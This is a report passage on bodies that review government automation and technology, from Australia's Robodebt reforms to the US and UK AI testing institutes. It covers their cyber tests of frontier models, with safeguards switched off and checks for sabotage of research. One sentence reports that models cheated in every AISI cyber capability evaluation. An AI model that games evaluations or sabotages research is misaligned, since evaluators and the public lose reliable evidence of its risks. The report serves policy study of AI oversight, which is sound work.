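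Holmes made 57 recommendations in the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme's *Report* (2023), including reinstating the ARC or a similar body, publishing important tribunal decisions on welfare, and obliging public servants to help the ombudsman. She also asked the government to consider a consistent legal framework for automation, and a body to monitor and audit automated decisions. The Australian Government counted 56 recommendations and accepted them all, at least in principle. It left out of its count, and rejected, a proposal to end the automatic secrecy of Cabinet documents. This was a significant exception because Cabinet secrecy was one reason the public did not learn how Robodebt worked.

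The *Administrative Review Tribunal Act 2024* replaced the Administrative Appeals Tribunal with a new tribunal and re-established the Administrative Review Council. The new tribunal's president must tell ministers, agencies and the Council about systemic problems that appear in the tribunal's cases, and must publish decisions with significant conclusions of law or implications for policy. The tribunal can compel a department to attend a hearing. The president can also send an important case to a special panel, whose decisions most other members must consider in similar cases.

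Kyrou admits that a department could still settle a case to avoid a ruling by the panel. He points out that the president could refer the problem to the ARC anyway, so a settlement would no longer hide it. The agency would then have three months to report to the ARC on what it had done about the problem. Carney thinks the new powers have largely closed off the tactics used in Robodebt, but he sees no guarantee that agencies will meet the deadline or fix the problem. The tribunal had finalised 4,358 social security cases by June 2025 and published 104 social security decisions by the end of July.

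The larger weakness is that the tribunal still learns about problems from people who appeal. In April 2022 Parliament gave officials discretion over whether to cancel an unemployed person's payments for failing to meet certain requirements, but the employment department's software kept cancelling them as if the law still required it. The ARC had warned against something similar in its 2004 report on automated decisions. According to Carney, the tribunal did not detect the error, and after recognising it the department took ten months to pause the cancellations.

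### The new ARC

*Appointments to re-establish the Administrative Review Council* (Attorney-General's Department, 2024) named four members, who began five-year terms on December 12, 2024. Margaret Allars, a barrister and professor of administrative law, chairs the council. The other three are Matthew Groves, a law professor who had served on the old council; Graeme Innes, a former disability discrimination commissioner; and Kerry Staines, who runs an organisation that works against family violence in Indigenous communities. The tribunal president, the ombudsman and the information commissioner are automatically members.

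Brookes puts the ARC's funding at around A$5 million. The law allows 13 members, but by the spring of 2026 the council had six. Innes no longer appeared on its list, and the Australian Government Directory's *Administrative Review Council* showed one vacancy among the four appointed positions. The government never filled all the seats, so the low number may not be a sign of neglect, but empty seats were an early sign of the old council's decline.

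The ARC can still only advise. It can inquire into systemic problems, write guidance and support the training of officials. The attorney-general must put its inquiry reports before Parliament, so the 2024 Act is more useful for making warnings public than for getting the government to act on them.

The council received its first referral from the tribunal on December 16, 2024, four days after its members started. The case again concerned how Centrelink assigned earnings to fortnights. When a person's pay period overlapped two Centrelink fortnights, the department's computers had divided the money unlawfully, producing at least 100,000 wrong payments.

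The Administrative Review Council (ARC) decided in March 2025 not to hold an inquiry. Its *Meeting of ARC 31 March 2025* (2025) records that members had considered responses from the attorney-general, the minister and the head of Social Services, but gives no reason for the decision. Someone later requested the minutes through Right to Know, a freedom of information website. The council may have had good reasons, because Social Services had already paused debt recovery and the legal question was going through the courts. Parliament later dealt with the errors by changing the law retrospectively and setting up a compensation scheme. Even so, the council should have explained its decision, because it is meant to make official decisions more open.

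In May 2025 the ARC chose to write a statement on the broader question of how agencies carry out court and tribunal decisions. This question was central to Robodebt because the department had complied with rulings one claimant at a time. The council hoped to publish the statement in February 2026, but some of those it consulted needed more time, and in late May it was still discussing how to finish the statement. Carney reports that the council finalised it during 2026.

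The council has also taken on three inquiries. It began one on social security at the attorney-general's request, with Robodebt in mind, according to the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 19 May 2025* (2025). Another concerns migration. The third, under way by May 2026, examines how the tax office recovers family assistance debts. This appears to be the second problem the tribunal referred to the council, which the council agreed to investigate in November 2025.

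None of the council's three inquiries had produced a final report by late July 2026, and the Administrative Review Council's *Meeting of ARC 29 July 2026* (2026) records that members were still discussing how to finish the one on social security. Nineteen months is a reasonable time for a small part-time body to set itself up and complete an inquiry, but Robodebt sent out 20,000 letters a week at its height, so a comparable program could reach more than a million people in that time. The inquiries are valuable, but they all concern existing arrangements and so are not ex ante review.

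### Rules for automated decisions

The government has been slower to regulate automation than to rebuild the tribunal and the ARC. By Carney's account, the legal framework that Holmes wanted was the main recommendation still outstanding in 2026. The Attorney-General's Department opened its consultation in November 2024, spoke to 46 organisations and received more than 40 formal submissions. Carney criticises the consultation paper for neglecting the question of who would monitor agencies and enforce the rules. He also objects to its question about how to balance transparency against protecting sensitive business information, because Holmes had said without qualification that independent experts should be able to examine the algorithms.

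Little followed until July 2026, when the government promised a framework, led by the attorney-general, to regulate automated decisions in federal agencies. iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* also reported this plan. Carney found too little detail in the announcement to be optimistic.

In September Kate Chaney, an independent member of Parliament, introduced her own bill. According to OPAX's *Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill 2026* (2026), agencies would have to assess the risks before automating significant decisions, explain those decisions to the people affected and ensure that a human could override high-risk systems. The bill would also create a public register of systems, allow the ombudsman to audit them and generally prohibit automating discretionary judgements. It covers much of what Holmes recommended, but its prospects are poor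 without government support. The House has removed four of Chaney's earlier bills from its agenda.

Australia's AI Safety Institute does not fill the gap. The government established it in 2026, under a National AI Plan published in December 2025, to oversee the adoption of AI across government and help agencies coordinate. Carney considers its enforcement powers unclear. The government had earlier proposed compulsory safeguards for high-risk AI, but after the 2025 election it prioritized productivity and chose to rely mainly on existing laws. Even with clear powers, an AI institute might not examine a program like Robodebt, because the software did little more than match records and perform division.

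No Australian law requires anyone outside an agency to review an automated program before its launch. Under a government policy of December 2025, agencies are to assess the risks of their own uses of AI. From December 10, 2026, privacy law will require them to disclose any use of personal information to automate significant decisions, but not to explain how the system works. Services Australia, which replaced Human Services, says it tests new systems in a controlled environment before using them on the public. Holmes also recommended that every budget proposal state whether it needs new legislation, with any legal advice on that point attached. This is probably the most useful of the internal safeguards because it would have made the omission from the 2015 Cabinet proposal much harder, though Cabinet would still consider proposals in secret.

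Carney doubts that consultation before launch will work for the programs that most need it. He argues that a government expecting large savings from a measure will keep it secret until budget day, when it has already included those savings in the budget. He proposes starting such programs as trials that officials could change as they learned, although the Department of Finance would have to accept that some of the savings might disappear. He would also give a regulator power to enforce standards on systems already in use.

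Canada, by contrast, already requires federal departments to assess many automated systems before using them. Carney thinks a public hearing before an independent body, like those held before some planning decisions, would probably protect people well enough. Such a hearing would make the reviewer a gatekeeper, but he says it has never been a serious option, partly because of the cost and delay. The Australian Government agreed with Holmes that her recommendations alone could not prevent another Robodebt, and that much would depend on "the will of the government of the day".

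## Other bodies that were closed and revived, or were never closed

### The Administrative Conference of the United States

The Congress that defunded OTA also closed the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), an independent agency that studies how federal departments write rules, decide cases and deal with the public. Its subject is similar to that of Australia's ARC. A witness from the Congressional Research Service recalled in 2010 that Congress created ACUS in 1964 but did not fund it until 1968.

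*An Informal Legislative History of the Reauthorization of the Administrative Conference* (Jensen, 2015) describes the Conference's closure and revival. Susan Jensen worked for the House Judiciary Committee and took part in the revival, so she is well informed but sympathetic to the Conference.

ACUS got a lot of expert work for little money. It hired academics, who accepted low fees because the work gave them access to officials and a chance to change what agencies did. Committees of ACUS members met in public to turn the academics' reports into draft recommendations, and the full membership met twice a year to vote on them. The members were senior government lawyers, professors and private lawyers, and those from outside government were unpaid.

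ACUS's recommendations were not binding, but by its own count, more than two-thirds of the roughly 200 it issued before 1995 took effect at least in part. "In part" could include minor changes, and a body that works by consensus tends to propose what agencies will accept. But working by consensus also had an advantage, because many of the officials who had to carry out a recommendation had helped write it.

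In 1995 the House passed a funding bill that gave ACUS money only to shut down. The Senate then voted to restore $1.8 million. The amendment's sponsors were Charles Grassley of Iowa and the subcommittee chairman, Richard Shelby of Alabama, even though Shelby dismissed ACUS that summer as "basically a waste of money". Supreme Court Justices Antonin Scalia, who had chaired ACUS in the 1970s, and Stephen Breyer, who had taken part in its work for more than a decade, wrote letters defending it. Negotiators from the two chambers dropped the $1.8 million anyway and left $600,000 for an orderly closure. ACUS stopped work on October 31, according to the *Administrative Conference of the United States Historical Supplement* (Pritzker, 2015). The bill became law on November 19, the same day as the one that ended OTA's funding.

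Jensen finds no definitive reason for the decision. Few legislators or voters saw the work ACUS did, and a witness for the American Bar Association admitted in 1994 that administrative procedure was "not sexy stuff". Shelby called its work redundant, and the new majority wanted fewer agencies. ACUS had also angered some administrative law judges, who hear cases inside agencies. It had proposed periodic reviews of their performance and had refused to back a plan, popular with some of their organizations, to move them into a separate corps outside the agencies. Jensen offers no evidence that the judges' anger changed any votes, so ACUS's obscurity and the majority's wish to cut agencies seem the safer explanations.

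Congress hardly seems to have noticed that it had closed ACUS. Only nine months before the closure, it had ordered ACUS to study the rights of employees at GAO, the Library of Congress and the government's printing office. For more than ten years after the closure, members kept introducing bills that would have given ACUS new duties. Jensen suggests that supporters would see this as lasting recognition of its worth. It is at least as likely that the bills' drafters copied old wording and didn't know ACUS had closed.

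### Fifteen years to reopen

Congress had never repealed the 1964 act, so ACUS needed only money and a chair. It took supporters until 2010 to get both.

Chris Cannon, a Utah Republican who took over the relevant House subcommittee in 2003, championed the campaign. He had worked on coal regulation at the Interior Department, and his brother had been a member of ACUS. His staff relied heavily on Jeffrey Lubbers, who had been the agency's research director until it closed. The American Bar Association also wrote to the appropriations committees year after year.

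President George W. Bush had just promised to simplify regulation, and Cannon knew that Democrats might see a revived ACUS as part of that effort. So his staff approached Breyer, a Democratic appointee, who brought in Scalia, his conservative colleague. The two justices testified together on May 20, 2004, and Scalia called ACUS "an enormous bargain". The drafters of Cannon's bill also left out any demand for "sound science", a phrase Democrats associated with attacks on health and safety rules. The bill eventually had 17 Democratic and 18 Republican cosponsors, and both chambers passed it that October without a recorded vote.

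The law allowed Congress to spend $3 million on ACUS in 2005, but the appropriations committees provided nothing. Some House members believed that the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees agencies for the president, already did the same work. Cannon's staff asked the Congressional Research Service for a memo to correct them. OTA's defenders had faced the same charge of duplication.

Meanwhile, Cannon's subcommittee ran its own review of administrative law, which filled 1,436 pages by the end of 2006. One of its studies was meant to examine how agencies chose their scientific advisers and guarded against conflicts of interest. Several agencies were reluctant to take part, even after the subcommittee's senior Democrat and senior Republican wrote to them jointly, and the researchers never finished the study. Jensen argues that ACUS would have had more success because many of its members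 came from the agencies. This is some of the best evidence of what was lost when ACUS closed, because Congress tried to do the work itself and failed.

Cannon lost his seat in a 2008 primary, before the money arrived. In March 2009 Congress included $1.5 million for ACUS in a spending bill. But ACUS could not start work without a chair, and only the president could nominate one. By June it had hired nobody and spent nothing, which the House Appropriations Committee gave as its reason for refusing a larger budget for the next year. President Obama nominated Paul Verkuil, a law professor, in November. The Senate confirmed him in March 2010, and the members met in December for the first time in 15 years.

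ACUS was revived slowly, but its supporters had advantages that OTA's have never had. ACUS cost about a tenth as much as OTA, and its revival began with a chairman in the majority party. Better procedure also appealed both to people who wanted less regulation and to people who wanted regulation to work.

When Scalia testified again in 2010, he said he wasn't sure that ACUS's obscurity was "all bad". He had worried that interest groups might take over its studies if they became politically important. He may have been right, but its obscurity also left it with few defenders in 1995.

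### ACUS on AI, and its position in 2026

In December 2020, ACUS published *Statement #20 Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a list of issues for agencies to consider when they adopt or modify AI systems. ACUS accepted that AI might make decisions cheaper and more consistent, but was concerned that AI could displace "human decision making and discretion". The ARC had raised much the same concern 16 years earlier.

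ACUS held public forums on the government's use of AI in November 2024, as the administrative law blog Notice & Comment announced. A month later it adopted a recommendation on how agencies can safely use AI and other algorithms to enforce regulations. The Regulatory Review's *Toward a More Accessible and Accountable Administrative State* introduces a series of essays on that and other recommendations from the same meeting. Enforcement is a sensible place to start because a program that helps decide which companies to inspect can do a lot of damage without making a formal decision.

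On November 19, 2026, ACUS asked the public for views on generative AI in agency adjudication, which means deciding individual cases such as benefit claims. The announcement, carried by Targeted News Service, renamed the technology "generative super intelligence". According to Notice & Comment's *ACUS Update* (2026), ACUS began looking in April for a researcher for another new project, on how agencies should prevent, detect and resolve overpayments. Overpayments were the problem that led Australia to Robodebt.

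All this is general advice to agencies on good practice. ACUS does not examine individual systems before agencies deploy them, and its present staff could hardly do so for more than a few.

ACUS's position in 2026 looks fairly secure. The White House's *Other Independent Agencies* (2026), a chapter of the president's budget for fiscal year 2027, proposes $3.43 million and 14 staff, about the same as in the two previous years. It also proposes cutting the Appalachian Regional Commission, a development agency, from $200 million to $120 million, so the White House was not simply renewing every small agency's budget. Still, the $3.43 million is only 7 percent more than Congress authorized for ACUS in 2007, and prices have risen much more since then.

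The ACUS chair was vacant in January 2025, according to a staff chart from ACUS (2025). The agency had stayed shut in 2009 because it had no chair, but this time it had staff and a council that could act. ACUS's *Adoption of Recommendations* (2026) records four recommendations from its winter meeting, and the agency adopted four more on June 11.

### The Danish Board of Technology and its consensus conferences

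Denmark set up a temporary technology board in 1986 and replaced it with a permanent one in 1995. The 1995 act required the Danish Board of Technology to follow new technology, assess its consequences for society and individual citizens, and encourage public debate. The Board could choose its own methods, but the act favored methods that directly involved the public in the assessments.

The Board was more independent of politicians than OTA. Its governors decided what to study, and Parliament and the government could only suggest subjects. The minister for research picked the chair and three of the other ten governors, while trade unions, employers, local councils, research councils and other groups nominated the rest. Members of Parliament could not be governors, whereas legislators had run OTA's board. This design protected the Board from quarrels like the one over Senator Kennedy, but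 it also meant that no member of Parliament shared responsibility for the Board's work.

The Board's best-known method was the consensus conference, which it adapted from American medical conferences where specialists agreed on the best treatment for a disease. The Board gave the specialists' role to ordinary citizens.

The organizers recruited a panel of about 10 to 16 people with no professional stake in the subject, and tried to get a mix of ages, occupations and regions. The panel spent two weekends learning the basics, wrote the questions it wanted answered, and helped choose the experts. At a public conference lasting three or four days, the experts answered the questions and the panel then cross-examined them. The panel withdrew to write its report, looking for conclusions that every member could accept. On the last day it read the report aloud to the experts, politicians and journalists.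 The experts could correct factual errors but could not change the panel's judgments.

In 1989 a panel considered whether to allow food to be preserved with radiation. The panel was largely against it, and Parliament later decided to permit irradiation only for dried spices. Admirers of the method usually cite this example, though Parliament might have reached the same decision without the conference, since food irradiation was already unpopular in much of Europe.

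A panel of 14 cannot represent a country the way a survey of 1,000 people can, but it shows what people think after they have heard the evidence and argued about it, which a survey seldom captures. The method's weak points are that the organizers choose the briefing material and that the search for agreement can push a stubborn minority into silence. It also takes months to prepare, which is no great problem for a subject like food irradiation, but a company may release several new AI models in that time.

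Other countries copied the Danish Board of Technology's conferences, and the Board became better known abroad than most bodies of its size. In *Danish Board of Technology threatened with closure* (2011), Vetenskap & Allmänhet, a Swedish group that promotes public engagement with research, called the Board a pioneer and credited it with tackling controversies such as climate change and genetically modified food.

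### Why Denmark closed the public board

On November 15, 2011, shortly after a change of government, all the parties in the Danish Parliament agreed on how to divide the country's research reserve for 2012. They increased it by 300 million kroner, to 986 million, and paid for part of the increase by ending the Board's grant. Folketinget's *Forslag til Lov om ophævelse af lov om Teknologirådet* (2012), the bill that carried out the agreement, puts the grant at 10.5 million kroner for 2011. That was about €1.4 million, or 3.5 percent of the increase, and the parties could have found it in many other places.

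Three days after the deal, the heads of Europe's parliamentary technology assessment bodies wrote to the president of the Danish Parliament. Their open letter, sent through their network, EPTA (2011), said they were "very surprised" and warned that Denmark might cut itself off from international work in which it had a leading role. The chair of the German parliament's technology assessment committee, who held EPTA's presidency that year, made the same protest in the Deutscher Bundestag's *Planned Closure of the Danish Board of Technology*. This support from abroad was good evidence of the Board's standing in its field, but it gave Danish politicians little reason to reopen an agreement that every party had signed.

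Morten Østergaard, the minister for research, introduced the bill on February 1, 2012. In *Skriftlig fremsættelse*, his written statement to Parliament, Østergaard (2012) said the bill was meant to carry out the agreement and to open up the field that the Board had looked after until then. The bill contained no complaint of bias, slowness or duplication by the Board, and the only saving claimed in it was about 10 million kroner a year.

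The explanation closest to the Board's own view is in the Danish entry, from March 2013, in EPTA's *Comparative Table of Parliamentary TA Institutions*. According to the entry, members of Parliament generally thought highly of the Board but had less and less use for it. Danish politics had divided into two blocs over the previous decade. The blocs talked to each other less, so they had less need of an independent assessment, and over five years they asked for far fewer parliamentary hearings. They did still agree on where to find the money. The drop in hearings is useful evidence because it began before anyone proposed closing the Board. The entry's explanation resembles Goldman's account of OTA, which she thinks closed for lack of demand.

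Denmark's closure process was more open than Australia's. The government consulted many organizations, including the Board itself, and Parliament had to pass a law to repeal the 1995 act. The repeal also made a public board harder to bring back, because it would need a new act as well as a budget.

### Living on projects

A private, non-profit foundation took over the Board's work and name on June 20, 2012. Parliament's research committee was pleased that a solution had been found, and said the foundation should keep working for decision makers at every level, including Parliament. But the committee added in a published report that this cooperation must not give the foundation a claim on Parliament's resources.

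The foundation had to earn its income from projects. The old Board had already done some paid work for Danish municipalities and regions, government agencies, the European Commission and the European Parliament. The foundation hoped to add charities, groups of companies and the Danish Parliament. It expected a turnover of about 9 million kroner a year, which was less than the old Board's public grant alone.

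The foundation gained some freedom. Ministers did not appoint its governors, and a single annual budget deal could not end it. It could work more for local councils and European institutions, which make many of the decisions that matter for technology, and could apply its methods to problems in which technology played a small part. It could also set up companies for particular lines of business. The old Board had run a worldwide citizens' consultation on global warming, and the foundation saw such international projects as a main part of its future.

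The biggest loss was control over what to study. Under the 1995 act, the governors could spend public money on a question that nobody in power had asked, whereas the foundation needs to find someone who will pay. EPTA's table describes the foundation's rules for keeping projects at arm's length from their funders. These rules can protect a study's findings once it begins, but they don't help when no funder wants the study. This is a serious gap in early warning, since the people best able to pay for an assessment of a new technology are often those who plan to sell it or have already decided to use it.

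The link with Parliament also loosened. The research committee was expected to name two members of the foundation's large advisory group, the board of representatives. An evaluation in 2013 was meant to settle the rest of the relationship. The foundation still counted parliamentary work among its main tasks, but Parliament no longer had to pay for any of it.

### The British and German offices

The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) and Germany's Office of Technology Assessment at the Bundestag (TAB) have operated continuously since about 1990. Each is smaller than OTA was, and neither has a statute of its own.

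The UK's Parliamentary Office of Science and Technology (POST) began in 1989 on private donations, after the government declined to fund it. Parliament took over its funding in 1993, at first for a limited period, and made the office permanent in 2001. It was at greatest risk in those first 12 years, when its supporters had to argue successfully for it several times. It is now part of the House of Commons administration and serves both Houses, which share its costs. It has no separate budget line in a government department, so a minister looking for savings cannot close it. The two Houses could still close it by an ordinary administrative decision, without passing a law.

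POST's board, which includes MPs and peers from several parties, outside scientists and parliamentary officials, oversees the office and approves its subjects. Its standard product is the POSTnote, a briefing of about four pages that summarizes the research on a subject, goes through outside review and makes no recommendations. Doctoral students write many of them during three-month placements that research funders pay for, which keeps the office's costs low. A POSTnote has less depth than an OTA assessment, but it is meant for every member, not mainly for committee chairs, and a busy member can read it on the way to a debate.

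The German office took longer to create. Opposition members first proposed one in 1973, inspired by the new OTA, but successive majorities put it off until 1989. The ARC also owed its existence to an opposition. Governments have their own experts and less reason to want a rival source of advice.

TAB's legal basis is a section of the Bundestag's rules of procedure that makes one of its committees responsible for technology assessment. An outside research institution in Karlsruhe, now the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has run the office from the beginning under contracts that the Bundestag renews every few years. The Bundestag first tried the arrangement for three years and made it permanent in 1993. The office has recently cost roughly €2 million a year. The Bundestag can drop or replace the operator when each contract ends, but the institute has many other projects and could keep its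 researchers if that happened.

Committee members from each party group choose TAB's subjects, normally by agreement. This makes it hard for one party to use the office against another, but it also excludes some subjects that only one side wants to examine. The reports often run to more than 100 pages and usually take a year or more. The committee discusses each report and approves it for publication as an official Bundestag paper, without having to endorse its content. OTA's board did much the same when it voted to release a report.

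Both offices have worked on AI. POST published an introduction to AI in December 2023 and a briefing on its policy implications in January 2024, followed by briefings on AI in education and in mental healthcare. TAB examined discrimination by algorithms in 2020. In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, it gave the Bundestag a study of how such language models work and their possible uses and effects. That was very quick for technology assessment, and TAB managed it by writing a background paper instead of a full report.

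Neither office tests AI models itself. Like OTA, they rely on published research and outside experts, so they can explain to legislators what a kind of system may do but cannot check a company's claims about an unreleased model.

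## The American and British AI testing institutes since 2023

In November 2023, around the time of an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in England, Britain and the United States each set up a government body called the AI Safety Institute to test frontier models. The British institute belongs to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement and technical standards. Unlike the parliamentary offices in London and Berlin, both institutes can examine models directly, sometimes before release. But they can only advise, so a company may release a model despite their findings.

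Both institutes have since changed their names. The British one is now the AI Security Institute (AISI). The American one spent more than a year as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

### How the testing works

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model. When a developer keeps the weights private, testers depend on it for access, which developers provide voluntarily. The developer may let testers use the model before its public release, and may switch off some safeguards so that they can measure what the model can do, including tasks it would normally refuse. In late 2024, AISI published the results of two such tests, on Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, both carried out jointly with the American institute.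 A year later, it described tests on a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5.

Other developers release their weights for anyone to download. The testers can then examine the model without permission, but they usually begin after the release, when a warning is less useful.

AISI tests models on chemistry and biology, cyberattacks, ways around their safeguards, and whether they would sabotage research they were supposed to help with. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* (2026) describes one part of this work, a set of 95 "capture-the-flag" tasks at four levels of difficulty, in which a model must break into a system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that the model, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, succeeded 73 percent of the time on expert-level tasks. No model could complete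 any of these tasks before April 2025.

No general rule sets how long testers have to evaluate a model. According to CAISI (2026), the American center spent about three weeks testing GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16, 2026, and published a summary nine days after it finished. When testing takes place before a release, the developer controls the timetable because it chooses when to hand over the model and when to launch it.

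The developer normally receives the findings privately and can fix a weakness before launch, but it isn't required to. The public sees only what the institute decides to publish, usually a summary without the details that would help an attacker. Most of the assessments that the American center, CAISI, has published since 2025 have been of Chinese models. It found that Kimi K2 Thinking, released in November 2025, was the most capable Chinese model at the time but behind the leading American ones. Such reports are useful to people choosing a model or following the competition with China, but they contain much less about faults in the models most Americans use.

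### The test of Kimi K3

In July 2026 the two bodies jointly tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model on July 16 and planned to make the weights available by July 27. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) came out on July 23, four days before that deadline. The timing mattered in principle, because nobody can recall weights once people have downloaded them, but neither body had any power over Moonshot.

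One test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark that Carnegie Mellon University built from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. The model receives a vulnerability and tries to turn it into a working attack. It earns credit for each stage it reaches, from crashing the program to the most serious outcome, running any code the attacker likes. Kimi K3 scored 32 percent, and GLM-5.2, the strongest open-weight model of the previous month, scored 24 percent. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage, while the leading models reached it in 20 of the 41 cases on average.

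The other test, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network of about 20 machines. A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete it. Kimi K3 had ten attempts, each with a limit of 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. It reached step 17 on average and completed all 32 steps once. GLM-5.2 reached step 11 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. The two most reliable models completed the attack six and seven times out of ten.

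A model that finishes one attempt in ten could have a true success rate anywhere from under 1 percent to about 45 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. The average number of steps is therefore better evidence than the number of completed attacks that Kimi K3 was behind.

The testers also placed the models on a common scale of cyber ability, on which every 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model has an even chance of solving a task, a model rated 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1, or a chance of about 91 percent. Kimi K3's rating had a wide margin of error because it depended on ExploitBench alone. The way Moonshot hosted the model had limited which tests the institutes could run.

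The testers compared Kimi K3 with American models whose safeguards they had switched off, but the public versions of those models have them on. Kimi K3's safeguards did not prevent it from attempting attacks. So although Kimi K3 was less capable than the best American models, an ordinary user with bad intentions might have gotten more help from it than from their public versions.

The simulated network was also an easy target. It had no defenders, the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms, and the designers had deliberately left a way in. The institutes say that finishing the attack shows a model can break into small, poorly protected networks when it is told to and given initial access. It doesn't show what would happen at a well-defended bank. On the other hand, the result may understate the danger because of the token limit, since AISI has found that raising such limits changes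 how capable a model appears. AISI also reported in July 2026 that it had found models cheating in all its cyber capability evaluations.

Tests like this become outdated quickly. In April, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model AISI tested to finish The Last Ones. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. By July, four closed models had finished it. AISI had already warned that simulations without defenses would soon be too easy to tell the best models apart, and it planned harder ones with active monitoring. A testing body has to keep rebuilding its tests, which takes money and experienced staff.

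### The American center from 2023 to 2026

The American institute began under President Biden and relied on companies' cooperation from the start. It signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in August 2024, according to the EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025), and later had testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI.

In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's commerce secretary, dropped "safety" from the American institute's name and called it CAISI. CDO Magazine's *AI Safety Institute Renamed as Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) quotes the administration's complaint about "censorship and regulations". But CAISI stayed within NIST and continued to evaluate models. NIST (2025) described it as the AI industry's main point of contact in the government.

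The second renaming had less to do with the center itself. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed an order to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" (White House, *Fact Sheet*, 2026), and by mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists among its tasks testing for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad. The same small staff therefore tests American companies' models and defends those companies' interests overseas. It can do both, but a critical report on an American model could make it harder to defend the companies' interests.

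The center has never had much money. Congress gave it up to $10 million for fiscal year 2026, less than half of what OTA received in 1995, even before adjusting for inflation. Some members of the House have supported funding it, however. *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026) argues for investing in NIST and the center, and calls NIST "a trusted and impartial leader" on technical standards.

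In April 2026 the administration appointed Collin Burns, a respected researcher who had worked at Anthropic, to lead the center, and removed him four days later. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* says the White House intervened, partly out of antipathy toward Anthropic. Concern about his impartiality would have been reasonable, since the center tests Anthropic's models, but the administration presumably knew where Burns had worked when it appointed him.

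His successor, Chris Fall, who had served in the Energy Department during Trump's first term, resigned in July after three months. Mullick (2026), in *Indian American Arvind Raman named Trump's AI safety chief*, reports that the Commerce Department gave no reason. Arvind Raman, who runs NIST and used to be dean of engineering at Purdue University, took over as acting director. In November the center still had no permanent director.

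The center also became less open. In May the Commerce Department removed without explanation the part of its website that described the testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments of models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected on June 30 in a letter to two White House officials: Michael Kratsios, who directs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director (Office of Senator Ted Budd, *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models*, 2026). Lutnick, whose department runs the center, received only a copy. Budd evidently thought the White House controlled publication. He made an argument about competition, writing that high-quality research from the center helps the people who develop American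 models and the benchmarks for testing them (Budd, 2026).

The ban, if it was ever complete, did not last. The center released a summary of its work on GLM-5.2 on July 17 and its Kimi K3 results on July 23. The full GLM-5.2 report, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is 21 pages long. On August 13, Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with competition from the Chinese Communist Party, asked Lutnick why the center no longer published its findings on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, 2026). In his letter (Khanna, 2026), he also linked this gap to the lack of a permanent leader. Ordinary disarray is a plausible explanation, since an administration that wants to beat China has no obvious reason to hide such findings.

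By November the center had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). OpenAI, whose models the center tests, had already asked policymakers to give the center more money and support.

### Closer to the White House

On October 12, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information, a technology news site, that three of the center's senior officials would move to the White House and report to Kratsios and Cairncross. Lutnick had invited the two men to help manage the center about six months earlier, around the time of Burns's removal, so the White House's influence probably dates from then. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press, whose story ABC News carried, that the center's officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

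Some critics fear that White House officials could now soften or suppress a finding that embarrassed an AI company. Nobody has shown that this has happened, but with so few published reports, outsiders would find it hard to tell. The administration also has a stake in the results because it has promised that the US will lead in AI. The informality of the arrangement makes the problem worse, because with a written order Congress would at least know who may see a draft and who may change it.

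Others think the move could give the center more prominence and perhaps more money. A White House official told The Information that poor coordination with the Commerce Department had made it necessary to bring the center's leaders closer to the people who decide AI policy. This argument has some merit, because the center has a role in the administration's voluntary testing of models before release. Executive Order 14409 sets a review period for that testing, and a warning that took weeks to pass through the Commerce Department might arrive after the launch. OTA had credibility, but too few people used its work, which is unlikely to be a problem for testers who work beside the president's advisers.

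Which reading is right depends partly on how independent the center was before. It was always a unit of a Cabinet department, and its director could lose the job in four days, so it had no legal protection to lose. It did have NIST's reputation for keeping measurement apart from politics, and the new arrangement puts that reputation at risk. The more hopeful reading has less evidence so far. By November, the center still had a budget of $10 million a year and an acting director.

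### The bill to put the center into law

On June 25, 2026, the House science committee unanimously approved a bill to establish the center in law. The bill's sponsor is Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who later cosponsored the bill to revive OTA. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that the bill would rename the center as the Center for AI Security and Innovation, authorize $20 million a year for it from 2027 to 2032, and cap the number of "critical technical experts" it may hire.

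Obernolte considered $20 million "insufficient" for the duties in his bill. He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million and another to remove the cap on experts, then withdrew both because nobody yet knew the right numbers. Brian Babin, the committee's Republican chairman, also wanted more money but did not want a higher figure to endanger the bill. Even $100 million would be much less than the leading AI companies spend, though more than the British institute's budget.

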